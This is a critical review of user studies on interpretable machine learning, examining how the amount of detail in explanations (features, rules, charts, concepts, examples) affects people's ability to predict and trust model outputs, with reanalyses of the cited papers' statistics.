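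The other was anchoring, in which a number people have in mind pulls their later estimates towards it. In Experiments 1 and 2, people estimated the sale price while their own guess about the model's prediction was still on the screen. Those with the visible two-feature model were good at guessing its predictions, so their guess for apartment 12 was much too high for the sale price. People with hidden coefficients tended to assume that the model would allow for the strange layout, and guessed lower. In Experiment 3, the number on the screen was the person's own first estimate of the sale price, which the model could not have influenced.

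Experiment 4 was designed to distinguish between these explanations. Its 800 new participants never guessed the model's prediction, so they had no such guess to anchor on. All of them were given the two-feature model, with its coefficients either visible or hidden. Half saw a red message above the two strange apartments warning of "an unusual combination of # Bedrooms and # Bathrooms", and another line below asking them to take this into account. One of the strange apartments was the old apartment 12, and the other had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

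Without the message, people who could see the model's coefficients again stayed closer to the inflated prices (t(393) = −3.65 for the larger apartment and t(395) = −3.51 for the smaller one, both p < 0.001). Nobody had made a guess about the model beforehand, so anchoring on such a guess cannot explain this result.

The message led people to move further from the model's prices for both apartments (t(791) = −4.72 and t(795) = −5.00, both p < 0.001). Among those who saw it, the difference between people who could see the model's coefficients and people who couldn't was no longer significant (t(401) = −0.004, p = 0.996, and t(394) = −1.64, p = 0.10). The researchers concluded that the message helped people notice what overload might otherwise have made them miss.

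The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks, especially for the smaller apartment. A significant difference in one group and a non-significant difference in another do not show that the groups differ. If the comparisons with and without the message were about equally precise, the effect of visible coefficients shrank by about 2.6 standard errors for the larger apartment, which is convincing, but by only 1.3 for the smaller one.

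Besides drawing people's attention to the odd layout, the message also told them to take it into account. That instruction could have lowered their estimates even if they had already noticed the three bathrooms but trusted the price because they could see the formula behind it.

In both Experiments 1 and 2, people with the visible two-feature model ended up closest to the inflated price of apartment 12. Overload is also a strange explanation for this, because that model's formula has only three numbers. If too much detail were the problem, the visible eight-feature model should have been the worst for catching mistakes. Anchoring predicts the observed pattern, because people with the visible two-feature model were the best at guessing the model's prediction.

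Most plausibly, anchoring contributed to the results of Experiments 1 and 2, and visible coefficients also have some effect of their own, which may or may not be inattention. Experiment 4 did not include the eight-feature model, so it cannot show whether eight features overload people. The evidence for overload is still the unplanned comparison of simulation errors.

### How far the results reach

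Only 1,596 of the 3,800 participants did forward simulation. The others either had no model or took part in Experiments 3 and 4, which left that step out. The sample is still large, and the advantage of the visible two-feature model is big and consistent enough that chance is unlikely to explain it.

The bigger limitation is that the experiments compared only two features with eight. Errors might rise steadily between those numbers, or jump once the sum becomes too long to do in one's head, so the results cannot support a maximum of, say, four or five features. People also had to multiply coefficients by attribute values on their own, so the results may exaggerate the difficulty of reading eight bars in an attribution display.

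The researchers list other limits. They tested laypeople on one type of model in one domain, in a single short session. People may have found bathrooms and square footage an odd basis for a price, and might have reacted differently to bedrooms and bathrooms.

People with the two-feature model could also see six attributes that it did not use. Psychologists call this situation the "broken leg problem", after the example of a model that predicts well whether someone will go to the cinema but does not include the fact that the person has just broken a leg. Participants may have thought the model was leaving out something important, although the other six attributes barely improved its accuracy. This could have made them less willing to follow it, and might have hidden a benefit of the simpler model.

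The researchers did not record how people arrived at their answers, for example by asking them to think aloud, but the data could still offer some clues. If people who could see the eight-feature model's coefficients were trying to do the sum, their guesses should cluster around the totals they would get from common shortcuts and slips, such as leaving out the $260,000 adjustment. If they had given up on the coefficients, their guesses should look more like those of people who never saw them. The code and data for all four experiments are public, in a GitHub repository under the user name Foroughp.

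## Longer rules, busier charts and more concepts

The eight-coefficient display in the apartment-price experiments required people to work out a long sum. Other researchers have lengthened explanations that need little or no arithmetic, such as lists of rules, charts, and lists of objects in a photo. In most of these experiments, people could see the explanation while they answered, so the results mainly show how well they could use it.

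### Rules about aliens

In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) studied decision sets, which are lists of separate if-then rules. Participants read that a machine learning system had worked out some aliens' food preferences or the right medicines for them. The researchers chose aliens so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge of food or medicine. Each question was about a different alien, which discouraged people from carrying over what they had learned earlier.

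One example includes the rules "weekend and raining → sad" and "sad → vegetables and candy or spices". On a rainy weekend, the alien is sad, so a meal of spices fits the rules. In this verification task, participants saw a recommended meal or medicine and judged whether it fitted the rules, which it did in half of the questions.

A year later, much the same team added forward simulation, in which people chose the meal or medicine themselves (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019, *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*). Participants also answered verification questions, and counterfactual questions about whether a recommendation would become right or wrong if one observation changed.

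Both teams made the rules more complex in several ways:

- They increased the number of lines from 2 to 10.
- They increased the number of terms in each outcome, such as "vegetables" and "spices", from 2 to 5.
- They introduced up to five new terms, like "sad" in the example. The researchers call these "cognitive chunks".
- They repeated the conditions that applied to the alien up to five times across the rules.

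The researchers wrote all the rules by hand to resemble those a real system might produce. Narayanan's team recruited 600 people on Mechanical Turk and Lage's team recruited 900. Both teams dropped everyone who failed the practice questions, along with a few people who took very long over a single answer, which left 452 and 367 people respectively. The people dropped probably included those who find long rules hardest, so the results may understate the harm that complexity does.

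### Slower answers are not always worse answers

The table shows the average number of extra seconds people took for each addition, with the food version first and the medical version second. Both teams timed only correct answers.

| Addition | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 / 3.3 | 1.0 / 1.2 |
| One more term in each outcome | 1.3 / 1.7 | 1.6 / 2.4 |
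| One more new term | 8.4 / 4.6 | 5.9 / 6.0 |
| One more repetition | 2.4 / 2.1 | 0.9 / 1.9 |

New terms slowed people down the most. In the later study, going from one new term to five added about 24 seconds, while going from 2 lines to 10 added 8 or 9 seconds. One likely reason is that people needed every new term to reach the answer but could skip lines that did not apply to their alien. This fits Grether and Wilde's finding that the difficulty of a choice depends on how many attributes matter, not just on how many there are.

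Eight more lines added 26 to 30 seconds in the 2018 study, about three times as much as in the 2019 study. Lage and colleagues write that the effect of length was statistically significant only in the food version, but the p-values in their table are much smaller for the medical version. They probably swapped the names of the two versions in the text.

On average, people were 8 to 15 seconds faster when a new term's definition appeared in full wherever it was needed than when the term had a name. Both teams had expected the opposite. Replacing "sad" with "weekend and raining" throughout, for example, would make the lines longer but save people from looking up what "sad" means.

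The effects on accuracy were much less clear. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the changes had little effect on it, but judging by their figures, long rules may have lowered it somewhat. They describe the accuracy results as logistic regression weights, but the standard errors implied by the p-values are several times too small for that. The results make more sense as changes in the share of correct answers. On that reading, each extra line lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points in the food version (p = 0.004) and 1.7 in the medical version (p = 0.0001). Going from 2 lines to 10 would then lower accuracy by about 9 and 14 points, respectively. Only the medical result remains significant after correcting for the number of tests the researchers ran.

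New terms seemed to have the opposite effect. Each one raised accuracy by about 2 points in the food version and 4 in the medical version, though again only the medical result remains significant after the correction. People also took longer to answer these questions, and Narayanan's team suggest that complexity sometimes makes people think more carefully. But everyone answered the same ten questions, and each combination of settings appeared only once, so some questions with many new terms may just have been easy.

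The later study found no statistically significant effect on accuracy, after correction, from longer lists of rules or any other added complexity. The clearest hint of harm came from longer outcomes in the medical version, which had a logistic regression weight of −0.136 per term (p = 0.011), according to the team's technical report, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019). At that rate, someone who is right 90 per cent of the time with two terms would be right about 86 per cent of the time with five. The analysis combined the three tasks, so it gives no separate estimate for forward simulation.

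People mostly gave worse ratings when they took longer to respond. In the 2018 study, adding eight lines lowered the average rating by 1.3 to 1.5 points on a ten-point scale. In the 2019 study, adding four new terms made the task feel 0.7 to 1.0 points harder on a five-point scale. But people may have disliked the slow questions because workers on Mechanical Turk earn more per hour when they finish quickly. The ratings also did not always match accuracy. In the medical version of the 2018 study, new terms made people slower and more accurate but had no detectable effect on how they rated the explanation.

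Both teams told participants to put accuracy first and speed second. Lage's team think this is why the effects of complexity appeared in response time, which is plausible. People who take 24 seconds longer to reach the right answer have still understood the rules. The delay would matter more under a deadline, because people under time pressure in the team's pilot studies chose to guess rather than run out of time.

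### Why people may prefer a longer rule

The evidence that people prefer short rules is weak. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) collected about 3,000 judgements from 390 people on rules from four domains. They found no evidence that people preferred shorter rules, and in two of the domains people tended to prefer longer ones.

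The researchers were measuring plausibility, which they describe as roughly how likely a user is to accept a model as an explanation for a prediction. They distinguish this from comprehensibility, which is higher when people make fewer mistakes in applying a model to new cases. Correctness in forward simulation is close to comprehensibility. A rule can do well on comprehensibility and badly on plausibility, or the reverse. For example, people could easily predict the output of a model in which the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones, but they would not believe the model.

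A longer rule may seem better supported because it gives more reasons, but it leaves more values to check and covers fewer cases. For example, the invented rule "alcohol above 12 per cent → Type 2" requires checking one value. Adding "sulphates above 0.6 grams and pH below 3.3" to the conditions means checking three, and the rule then covers fewer wines. A person who knows only the longer rule has no basis for predicting the model's answer for the rest.

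Fürnkranz and colleagues connect the preference for longer rules to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge two things together more probable than one of them alone. If that is the cause, the preference is partly a mistake and a poor guide to how long an explanation should be.

There is also some evidence that fuller explanations improve understanding itself. Lage's team cite a 2013 study by Todd Kulesza and others, which found that more complete explanations were important for helping people form an accurate picture of how a recommendation system worked. The study was qualitative, so it does not show how much completeness helps or at what length the benefit would stop.

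### Counting the bends in a chart

The number of attributes is only a rough measure of how much there is to read in a chart, since a straight line and a line with five bends each show one attribute. In 2020, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, in *COGAM*, proposed counting "visual chunks" instead. They used models that predict house prices and compared three ways to explain them:

- A **sparse linear model** has one multiplier per attribute, drawn as a dot on a stick. The researchers call this a lollipop chart.
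- A **generalized additive model**, or GAM, has one line chart per attribute, showing how the predicted price changes as that attribute changes. The lines can curve.
- **COGAM** mixes the two. It keeps line charts for a few attributes where the curve matters, turns others into lollipops and leaves out the least useful.

The number of chunks in a curved line is the number of times the line changes direction, plus one. For example, if the predicted price falls as a house gets older, then rises, falls again and rises again, the line changes direction three times, so it has four chunks.

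The total cognitive load (CL), meaning the mental effort the display demands, is proportional to a weighted count:

CL ∝ C + αL + βB

C is the total number of chunks in the curved lines, L is the number of straight-line charts and B is the number of lollipops. The weights α and β are how demanding a straight line and a lollipop are compared with one chunk of a curve. A display with the four-chunk curve above, a second curve that only rises (one chunk) and six lollipops has a load of 5 + 6β.

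Abdul and colleagues estimated the weights by timing 305 people as they studied and memorised one of 27 displays, which covered 4, 8 or 12 attributes. Each chunk of a curve added 0.039 to the logarithm of the reading time, each straight-line chart 0.071 and each lollipop 0.048. By these figures, the four-chunk line takes about as much extra time as three lollipops.

Dividing by 0.039 gives α ≈ 1.8 and β ≈ 1.2. The published value of β is 0.686, which results from comparing a lollipop with a straight-line chart instead of a chunk of a curve. The load of the example display is about 12.4 with the recalculated value but 9.1 with the published one, so anyone using the published value would underestimate the load that lollipops add.

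The original regression raises a bigger problem for the idea that bends make a chart demanding. Each additional curved chart increased the logarithm of the reading time by 0.385, but each additional chunk within those charts reduced it by 0.073. The researchers got an increase in reading time per chunk only by combining the two figures, relying on the fact that displays with more curved charts also had more chunks. This overlap makes the separate effects hard to estimate, but the data don't support the claim that an extra bend slows people down. Counting charts might have worked as well as counting chunks. The full regression also explained only about a third of the variation in reading time.

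### Harder to remember, easier to use

For the main study, Abdul's team recruited 398 people, each of whom studied one of the three explanations. A test of chart-reading skills had excluded almost four-fifths of those who tried to take part. (The three published group sizes add up to 381, and the researchers do not explain the difference.)

The GAM had the most to read, and people spent significantly longer on it than on COGAM or the linear model (p = 0.0043). They were also worst at redrawing the GAM's charts from memory (p < 0.0001). COGAM and the linear model did not differ significantly on either measure. When people only had to match charts to attribute names, all three groups did about equally well, averaging 3.16 correct out of 4.

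The order reversed when people could see the explanation again and were asked how much the predicted price would change if an attribute went from one value to another. People with the GAM answered most accurately, followed by those with COGAM and then those with the linear model (p < 0.0001). People can read two prices off a line chart and compare them, but they have to multiply when they use a lollipop chart, and one participant complained of having to do "a large portion of the math".

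This is good evidence that the right amount of detail depends on whether people will have the explanation in front of them. However, the GAM had both more detail and a more convenient type of chart for these questions, so the effect of the amount of information can't be separated from the effect of its form. The questions were also only about the effect of changing one attribute, so they did not test forward simulation.

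Ratings of mental effort were high, averaging 5.77 out of 7, and did not differ significantly between the groups. The paper's results on how easy people found the explanations are unusable because the statistical test and the text beside it give opposite rankings of the groups.

### Eight, 16 or 32 concepts

Some explanations of image classifiers list concepts, which are recognisable things in a picture such as a bed or the sky. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) report that common methods draw on between 112 and 1,197 concepts. They also tested how many concepts people can handle.

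Each concept has a positive or negative weight for each type of scene, and the explanation's score for that type is the sum of the weights of the concepts present. In one example, a bed adds 4.2 to the score for "bedroom", a sofa subtracts 1.3 and a flower subtracts 0.1.

The 125 participants saw photos with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked which ones were present. As they marked concepts, the screen updated the scores of four possible scenes. They then chose the scene they thought the model had predicted. A comparison group saw ten example images for each scene instead of concepts. The researchers used only photos for which marking every concept correctly would give the model's actual prediction the highest score.

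| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per photo | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Share of present concepts recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | |
| Correct predictions of the model | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

People recognised a smaller share of the concepts as the list grew. They also spent less time on each one, about 2.2 seconds with 8 concepts and 1.4 with 32, so they may have been hurrying. The longer lists may also have included things that are harder to spot in a photo, like a light switch, which could explain part of the drop.

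People's predictions of the model barely changed. One reason may be that a few concepts account for most of the score. Missing the flower changes the bedroom score by 0.1, while missing the bed changes it by 4.2. However, the study could easily have failed to detect a real difference of ten points, because most groups had only 25 people and their scores varied widely.

The prediction figures for the concept groups also don't quite measure forward simulation, because Ramaswamy and colleagues based them on the scene that scored highest given the concepts each person had marked, not on the person's own final choice. Someone who marked the concepts badly but guessed the scene correctly from the photo would count as wrong.

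After the photos, participants chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts. Bar charts showed how often each explanation matched the model's predictions, so participants had to weigh simplicity against accuracy. The most popular choice was 16 concepts (33 per cent), followed by 8 (28 per cent) and 32 (21 per cent). Only 6 per cent chose 64, which leaves about 12 per cent who chose 4.

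From these results, the researchers derive "an upper bound of 32 concepts". This reasonably summarizes what people like, but no group had to use more than 32 concepts, and predictions were no worse with 32 than with 8. The better argument for short lists is that people took almost three times as long with 32 concepts as with 8, for no visible benefit. The researchers also had to halve the number of photos for the 32-concept group because the full set was too long and overwhelming.

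People can also like a short explanation without learning much from it. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, a 2025 paper on the design of explanations, reports that two users preferred guidance to seeing everything at once, and that another felt more confident after a "short and confident explanation" despite not fully understanding the system. These are comments from only three people.

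### Clinicians with increasingly detailed advice

Most of the experiments above used online workers and artificial problems. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) studied 28 healthcare professionals, mostly radiologists, who classified ultrasound images of breast tissue as healthy, benign or malignant.

The clinicians first worked alone, then went through four stages with an AI system, with ten images in each. In the first stage, they saw only the system's diagnosis. The second added probabilities for the three diagnoses, the third marked the suspected location of the tumour, and the fourth distinguished areas of high and low confidence within that location. After each stage, the clinicians rated mental demand and stress on five-point scales.

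More detail did not make the task feel more demanding. Average mental demand was 0.04, 0.18 and 0.11 points lower in the next three stages than in the stage that showed only a diagnosis, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Rezaeian and colleagues write in their discussion that the most detailed stage increased mental demand, but their results contradict this.

Stress was 0.39 points higher when the system marked the tumour's location (p = 0.015). The increases in the other two stages were smaller and not significant. One p-value of 0.015 among six comparisons is weak evidence, and stress oddly fell again when the display became still more detailed.

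Everyone also went through the stages in the same order, so practice and tiredness could have hidden an effect of the extra detail or created the appearance of one. The clinicians never had to predict the system's output, so the study can show how the extra detail felt to them but not whether it helped them understand the system better.

### Simple and complex decision trees

*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), a larger study, did test forward simulation. It compared explanations made of weights, rules or both. Its 340 participants predicted the output of a model that classified either wines or mushrooms, using six attributes for each. The rules were presented as a decision tree, which people read from the top, following a branch at each question until they reach an answer. The study used a simple tree for wines and a complex one for mushrooms.

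Weights were the most helpful explanation for wines, and rules were the most helpful for mushrooms. The researchers say this is because the wine attributes had roughly linear effects, which weights describe well, while the mushroom attributes did not. If size mattered most, rules should have done better with the wines. A short explanation of the wrong kind can therefore be less useful than a long one that suits the model. The study does not show that the mushroom tree needed to be so complex, because nobody saw a simpler one.

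## Learning a model's behaviour from examples

The experiments on rules, charts and concepts varied how much people saw on each screen. People may also understand a model better after seeing more of its decisions. Most of the evidence comes from tracking people's accuracy over a single session, because few experiments have given groups different numbers of cases to study.

### Learning when an AI makes mistakes

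In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how people learn when to trust an AI that gives no explanations. Participants played a game set on an assembly line. An AI called Marvin judged whether each object was defective, and the player either accepted its answer or pressed a "compute" button to get the right one. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. The researchers decided at random which objects counted as defective, so players could earn money only by working out when Marvin was wrong.

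Players predicted whether Marvin's answer would be right, whereas in forward simulation people predict the answer itself. The learning problem is similar, though, because players had to find out from feedback which attributes mattered.

On average, players got closer to perfect play as the rounds went on, but individual progress could be uneven. One player saw objects with three attributes, and Marvin was wrong about every small circle. After losing money on a small red circle, she began to override Marvin on those, but she kept accepting its answers on small blue ones. She later learned to override it on the blue ones, made another mistake on a red one, and only then treated all small circles alike. Most of her mistakes came before round 45.

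Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers for each condition and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who were not trying. This probably also removed some people who tried and failed to learn, so the results may make learning look easier than it is.

Players generally earned less when the objects had more visible attributes. One likely reason is that they had more possible rules to consider. If each attribute has two values, three attributes allow 12 rules of the form "small and circle", four allow 24 and six allow 60. The scores cover the whole session, so they do not show whether extra attributes only slow people down or stop some of them from ever finding the rule.

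Players also did worse when Marvin had two separate weaknesses, such as red squares and small circles. They did better when a single weakness involved more attributes, which the researchers put down to the errors being more specific. So adding a relevant attribute to the rule raised earnings, while adding an irrelevant one to the objects lowered them.

Random errors made learning harder. In some versions, Marvin was wrong on only 70 or 85 per cent of the objects that fitted the rule and was always right on the rest. Players still improved, and the share who made the best choice eventually reached 100 per cent. In another version, Marvin was also wrong on 15 per cent of the remaining objects. Players barely improved, and the share stayed near 50 per cent.

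This fits Brehmer's finding that people abandon good rules when a case contradicts them, but the payments may explain part of the result. When Marvin was always right outside the rule, accepting its answer there earned 4 cents every time. When it was wrong in 15 per cent of those cases, accepting earned an average of only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, so even a player who understood Marvin perfectly had little reason to accept its answers there.

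### Fifty trials with one clue

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, studied a simpler case, in which people had only one clue to whether an AI was right. In each of 50 trials, the 200 participants watched moving dots for a second, then saw the AI's answer about which colour had more dots, along with its confidence score. They judged whether the AI was right and then got feedback. Each colour had the same number of dots, so only the confidence score was useful.

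The AI was right half the time, so always trusting it would have given 50 per cent accuracy. Each participant saw one of four versions of the AI. The table shows how often people judged it correctly.

| Version of the AI | Trials 1–10 | Trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (more confident when right) | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (more confident when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

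Someone who used the confidence scores perfectly would have been about 97 per cent accurate. The reversed scores mirror the standard ones, so they contain the same amount of information. Yet 44 per cent of people with the reversed version were at most 60 per cent accurate over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15 per cent of people with the other versions. The number of cases people need therefore depends partly on what they expect before they start.

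Li and Steyvers fitted a model of learning to these answers:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

The AI's stated confidence is c, and v is the person's belief that the AI is right. The person's general trust in the AI is b, and w is how strongly their belief depends on the AI's confidence. After each trial, b and w change in proportion to how wrong the person's belief was.

For example, people's estimated starting values were on average b = 0.60 and w = 0.69. When the AI is 80 per cent confident, someone with these values believes it has an 83 per cent chance of being right. If the AI turns out to be wrong and the person learns at a rate of 0.2 (an invented figure), b falls to 0.43 and w to 0.46. The next time the AI is 80 per cent confident, the person believes it has about a 75 per cent chance of being right.

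The model's predictions matched people's answers on 75 per cent of trials. With the reversed AI, people who learned the pattern ended with a w of about −2.2. Those who did not learn it ended with a w near zero; they had apparently stopped trusting the confidence scores without learning to read them backwards. These values are estimates from the model, not direct measurements of what people believed.

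### Practice with highlighted curves

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tracked how 200 participants learned a forward simulation task with explanations. Participants predicted whether an AI would label a wiggly line "Class A" or "Class B", although there was no real AI. One stretch of each line decided its class, with a peak for A and a valley for B. The rest of the line had similar-looking random peaks and valleys.

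Highlighting marked the part of the line that supposedly mattered. Like an importance display, it showed where to look but not which class the evidence supported. People practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more without feedback. The highlighting stayed visible throughout.

The group whose highlighting was in exactly the right place had a running average clearly above chance by the seventh practice line, and was right 69 per cent of the time in the test. Three other groups had highlighting that covered only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of the right stretch. Their running averages never rose clearly above chance during practice, and they were right 63, 54 and 53 per cent of the time in the test, respectively.

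Individual results varied widely around these averages. Even with perfectly placed highlighting, some people predicted the class very well while others stayed near 50 per cent. Only 14 of the 51 people in that group could name the right pattern afterwards. More practice might have helped the others find it, but Baer and colleagues gave everyone the same 20 lines, so they could not test this.

### The same sixteen cases, studied twice

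The curves above show people improving as they see more cases, but not how much an explanation adds to each case. Hase and Bansal designed their experiment to measure this. (Mohit Bansal is a different researcher from Gagan Bansal, who led the assembly-line study.)

Their participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some worked with film reviews, and others with a table of data about people, which the model used to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The forward simulation test had four stages:

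1. People studied 16 cases with the model's outputs and the true answers, but no explanations.
2. They predicted the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new cases, depending on how much time they had.
3. They studied the original 16 cases again, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new cases again, without explanations.

The experiment also included a counterfactual test. People saw a case and the model's output, then predicted the output for an altered version of the case. They did this first without an explanation of the original case and then with one.

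The researchers compared LIME with four other kinds of explanation. Anchor gives a short rule that almost guarantees the model's output. The prototype method shows a similar case from the data, and the decision boundary method shows step by step how a case could change until the output flips. The composite method combines LIME with these three.

The table shows average accuracy before explanations and the change after them, in percentage points. One column combines both tests on the income data only, and the other combines the income data and film reviews for forward simulation only.

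| | Income data, both tests | Forward simulation, both datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| LIME | +11.3 (p = 0.014) | +5.7 (p = 0.20) |
| Anchor | +5.0 (p = 0.23) | +0.9 (p = 0.87) |
| Prototype | +1.7 (p = 0.71) | −2.6 (p = 0.57) |
| Decision boundary | +5.3 (p = 0.27) | −0.9 (p = 0.88) |
| Composite | +0.3 (p = 0.95) | −2.1 (p = 0.62) |

LIME with the income data produced the only statistically significant result in the table. Hase and Bansal conclude that LIME improves both forward and counterfactual simulation with this kind of data. But their figure combines the two tests, so much of the gain could have come from the counterfactual test, in which people could see the explanation while answering. The result would also not be significant after correcting for the ten comparisons in the table. With film reviews, accuracy started at 62.7 per cent and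 no explanation changed it significantly.

People saw the same 16 cases and answered the same questions both times, so a change in accuracy cannot be due to the second set being easier. But because the number of cases stayed the same, the experiment cannot show whether people would have done better with 32.

Hase and Bansal slightly overstate the role of the explanations by attributing any improvement to them alone, because people also saw the cases again and had a second try at the questions. No group restudied the cases without explanations, so the study did not measure how much this repetition helped. It probably did not help much, since four of the five changes in forward simulation were within three points of zero.

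It is also unclear how much people learned from the first 16 cases, because nobody took the test before studying them. An accuracy of about 70 per cent is well above chance, and because the test cases were balanced, people could not have reached it just by knowing the true answers. But some people may have started with assumptions about income or film reviews that happened to match the model's predictions, including its mistakes.

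### More reviews to learn from

A later experiment, in *Evaluating Explanations* (2020), gave people more cases with explanations. Each participant saw 40 film reviews with explanations of a model's outputs, then predicted its output for 20 new reviews without explanations. Explanations again did not clearly help. Hase and Bansal's participants had 16 or 32 test cases, which the paper misreports as the number of examples they trained on. Neither experiment compared people who had studied different numbers of cases.

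*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) let people experiment with the model as well. Its 173 participants predicted whether a model would label hotel reviews genuine or fake. People are only about 60 per cent accurate when they try to spot fake reviews themselves, so the participants had few useful assumptions to rely on. Some worked with a simple model that adds up a weight for each word, and others with BERT, a more complex language model.

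Each person worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with one test review after every two training reviews. They first guessed the model's output, then had up to three minutes to edit the review to make the model less confident in its original answer, without changing what the review said about the stay. The model's output and confidence updated as they typed. During training, most groups also saw highlighting on the words that mattered, while control groups saw no explanations.

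People made an average of 7.5 edits per review, so each person saw the model's output for about 225 different texts. Even so, their guesses were only slightly better than chance:

| Model | Explanation during training | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | None | 53.1% |
| Simple | Word weights | 54.5% |
| BERT | None | 57.1% |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4% |
| BERT | Integrated gradients (another way to score words) | 56.6% |
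| BERT | Word weights from a simple imitation of BERT | 60.5% |
| BERT | The same weights and a list of 40 telling words | 55.7% |

No explanation made a statistically significant difference. The figures combine guesses from the whole session, including early guesses made before people had learned much, so they may understate how well people could predict the model by the end. But the session lasted 90 minutes, so a large improvement should still have been visible.

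The 225 texts were also less useful than their number suggests, because they were variations on only 30 reviews. Editing a review can show how one word affects the model's output for that review, but a hotel review contains many words, and the next review will contain different ones. Marvin's players had to consider only a few attributes, which came up repeatedly.

Some people learned something about the model that their guesses did not show. The list of 40 words contained the 20 most strongly associated with each label. In the test, when the list was no longer available, people who had seen it lowered BERT's confidence by an average of 23.6 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for people without explanations. They also changed the model's answer for 31.6 per cent of the reviews, compared with 12.4 per cent. LIME and integrated gradients brought no such benefit in the test.

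One plausible reason is that the list summarised the model's overall behaviour, while the other explanations described one review at a time, so people had to find the pattern themselves. A person can also push the model's output in one direction by using a single remembered word, whereas predicting the output requires knowing how all the words combine.

Arora and colleagues report that, for the simple model, word weights significantly improved people's editing in the test, by about 3 points. This result is less certain, because the 95 per cent confidence interval in their table (−0.2 to 6.0) includes zero.

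### Which examples to show

Ten cases may be no more useful than five if they are all alike. For instance, ten strong wines that the model labels Type 2 do not help a person work out how weak a wine must be for the model to label it Type 1.

Bhatt, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *DIVINE*, developed a way to choose examples that avoids this problem. It starts with influence, an estimate of how much the model would change if a case were left out of the data it learned from. The most influential cases are often very similar to each other. DIVINE therefore picks the set of cases, S, with the highest value of

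influence(S) + γ × diversity(S)

where the number γ controls how much diversity counts. The software builds the set one case at a time, always adding the case that raises the total most.

To test this, the researchers showed 20 people points on a chart, coloured by the model's output, and asked them to draw the line where the output changes. Ten people saw sets of 5 points and the other ten saw sets of 10. The researchers compared each drawn line with the model's actual line using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions match, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

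| How the points were chosen | 5 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Influence and diversity (DIVINE) | 0.91 ± 0.25 | 0.99 ± 0.00 |
| Influence only | 0.59 ± 0.78 | 0.39 ± 0.88 |
| At random | 0.48 ± 0.81 | 0.33 ± 0.70 |

People who saw more points drew better lines on average with DIVINE, but worse ones with the other two methods. This is one of the few direct comparisons of people who saw different numbers of cases, but with ten people in each group, all three differences could easily be due to chance. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the improvement with DIVINE is about one standard error, and the other two declines are about half a standard error.

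The evidence that DIVINE's points are better than the most influential ones is stronger (p = 0.011), but it also depends on very few people. Similarity scores range from −1 to 1, so ten scores can average 0.39 with a spread of 0.88 only if most are close to those limits, with roughly seven near 1 and three near −1. Three people who drew very different lines could therefore account for most of the gap.

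The task was also unusually easy to show on a chart, because the model used only two attributes and its boundary was a straight line. Bhatt and colleagues hope to extend the study to more attributes. People could not see a boundary across five attributes on a single chart, and they would probably need more examples to locate it.

The choice of examples could also have affected the results with LIME and Anchor. Hase and Bansal note that both methods have ways to select a small set of cases that covers the data well. They did not use these selection methods, partly because the other explanations had no equivalent. They acknowledge that LIME and Anchor might have done better in forward simulation with them.

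Researchers sometimes test example selection on simulated users instead of people. One test in *I-CEE* (2023), a paper on choosing images to explain a classifier, varies the share of available images that a simulated user gets.

### How many examples to show

In *Overlooked and Underutilized*, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) argue for explaining models of table data with typical cases, or prototypes, but warn that too many prototypes overwhelm people. Many methods produce a fixed number of prototypes for each type of output, so the list grows with the number of output types. They call for experiments on how the number of prototypes affects people's performance and response times, to find an equivalent of Miller's "seven plus or minus two" for table data.

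Their warning is reasonable, but it rests on theories of memory rather than new experiments with people. Like attribute values, prototypes can stay on the screen, so Miller's limit does not directly apply. The number of attributes also matters, since four wines with five attributes each have 20 values in total, while four cases with 500 attributes each have 2,000. Karolczak and Stefanowski suggest showing only small groups of related attributes, such as a large floor area, a central location and a recent building date for a luxury property. They acknowledge that software for finding such groups in table data is still at an early stage.

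In Hase and Bansal's experiment, the prototype method raised people's accuracy by 9.5 points in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032), but not in forward simulation. Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people can see them next to the case in question. Each explanation contained one prototype, so the experiment does not show whether more would have been better.

### More variables and more reliance on AI

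People who face too many attributes may accept the AI's answer instead of trying to understand the case. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, report that earlier studies classed tasks with four variables as low complexity, eight as medium and twelve as high. People relied more on AI as complexity increased, which Ziadeh and Knoche attribute to a desire to reduce mental workload.

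In the apartment-price experiments, the number of features the model used did not significantly affect how closely people followed it. However, all participants saw the same eight attributes, whereas the survey covers tasks in which people themselves have more variables to consider.

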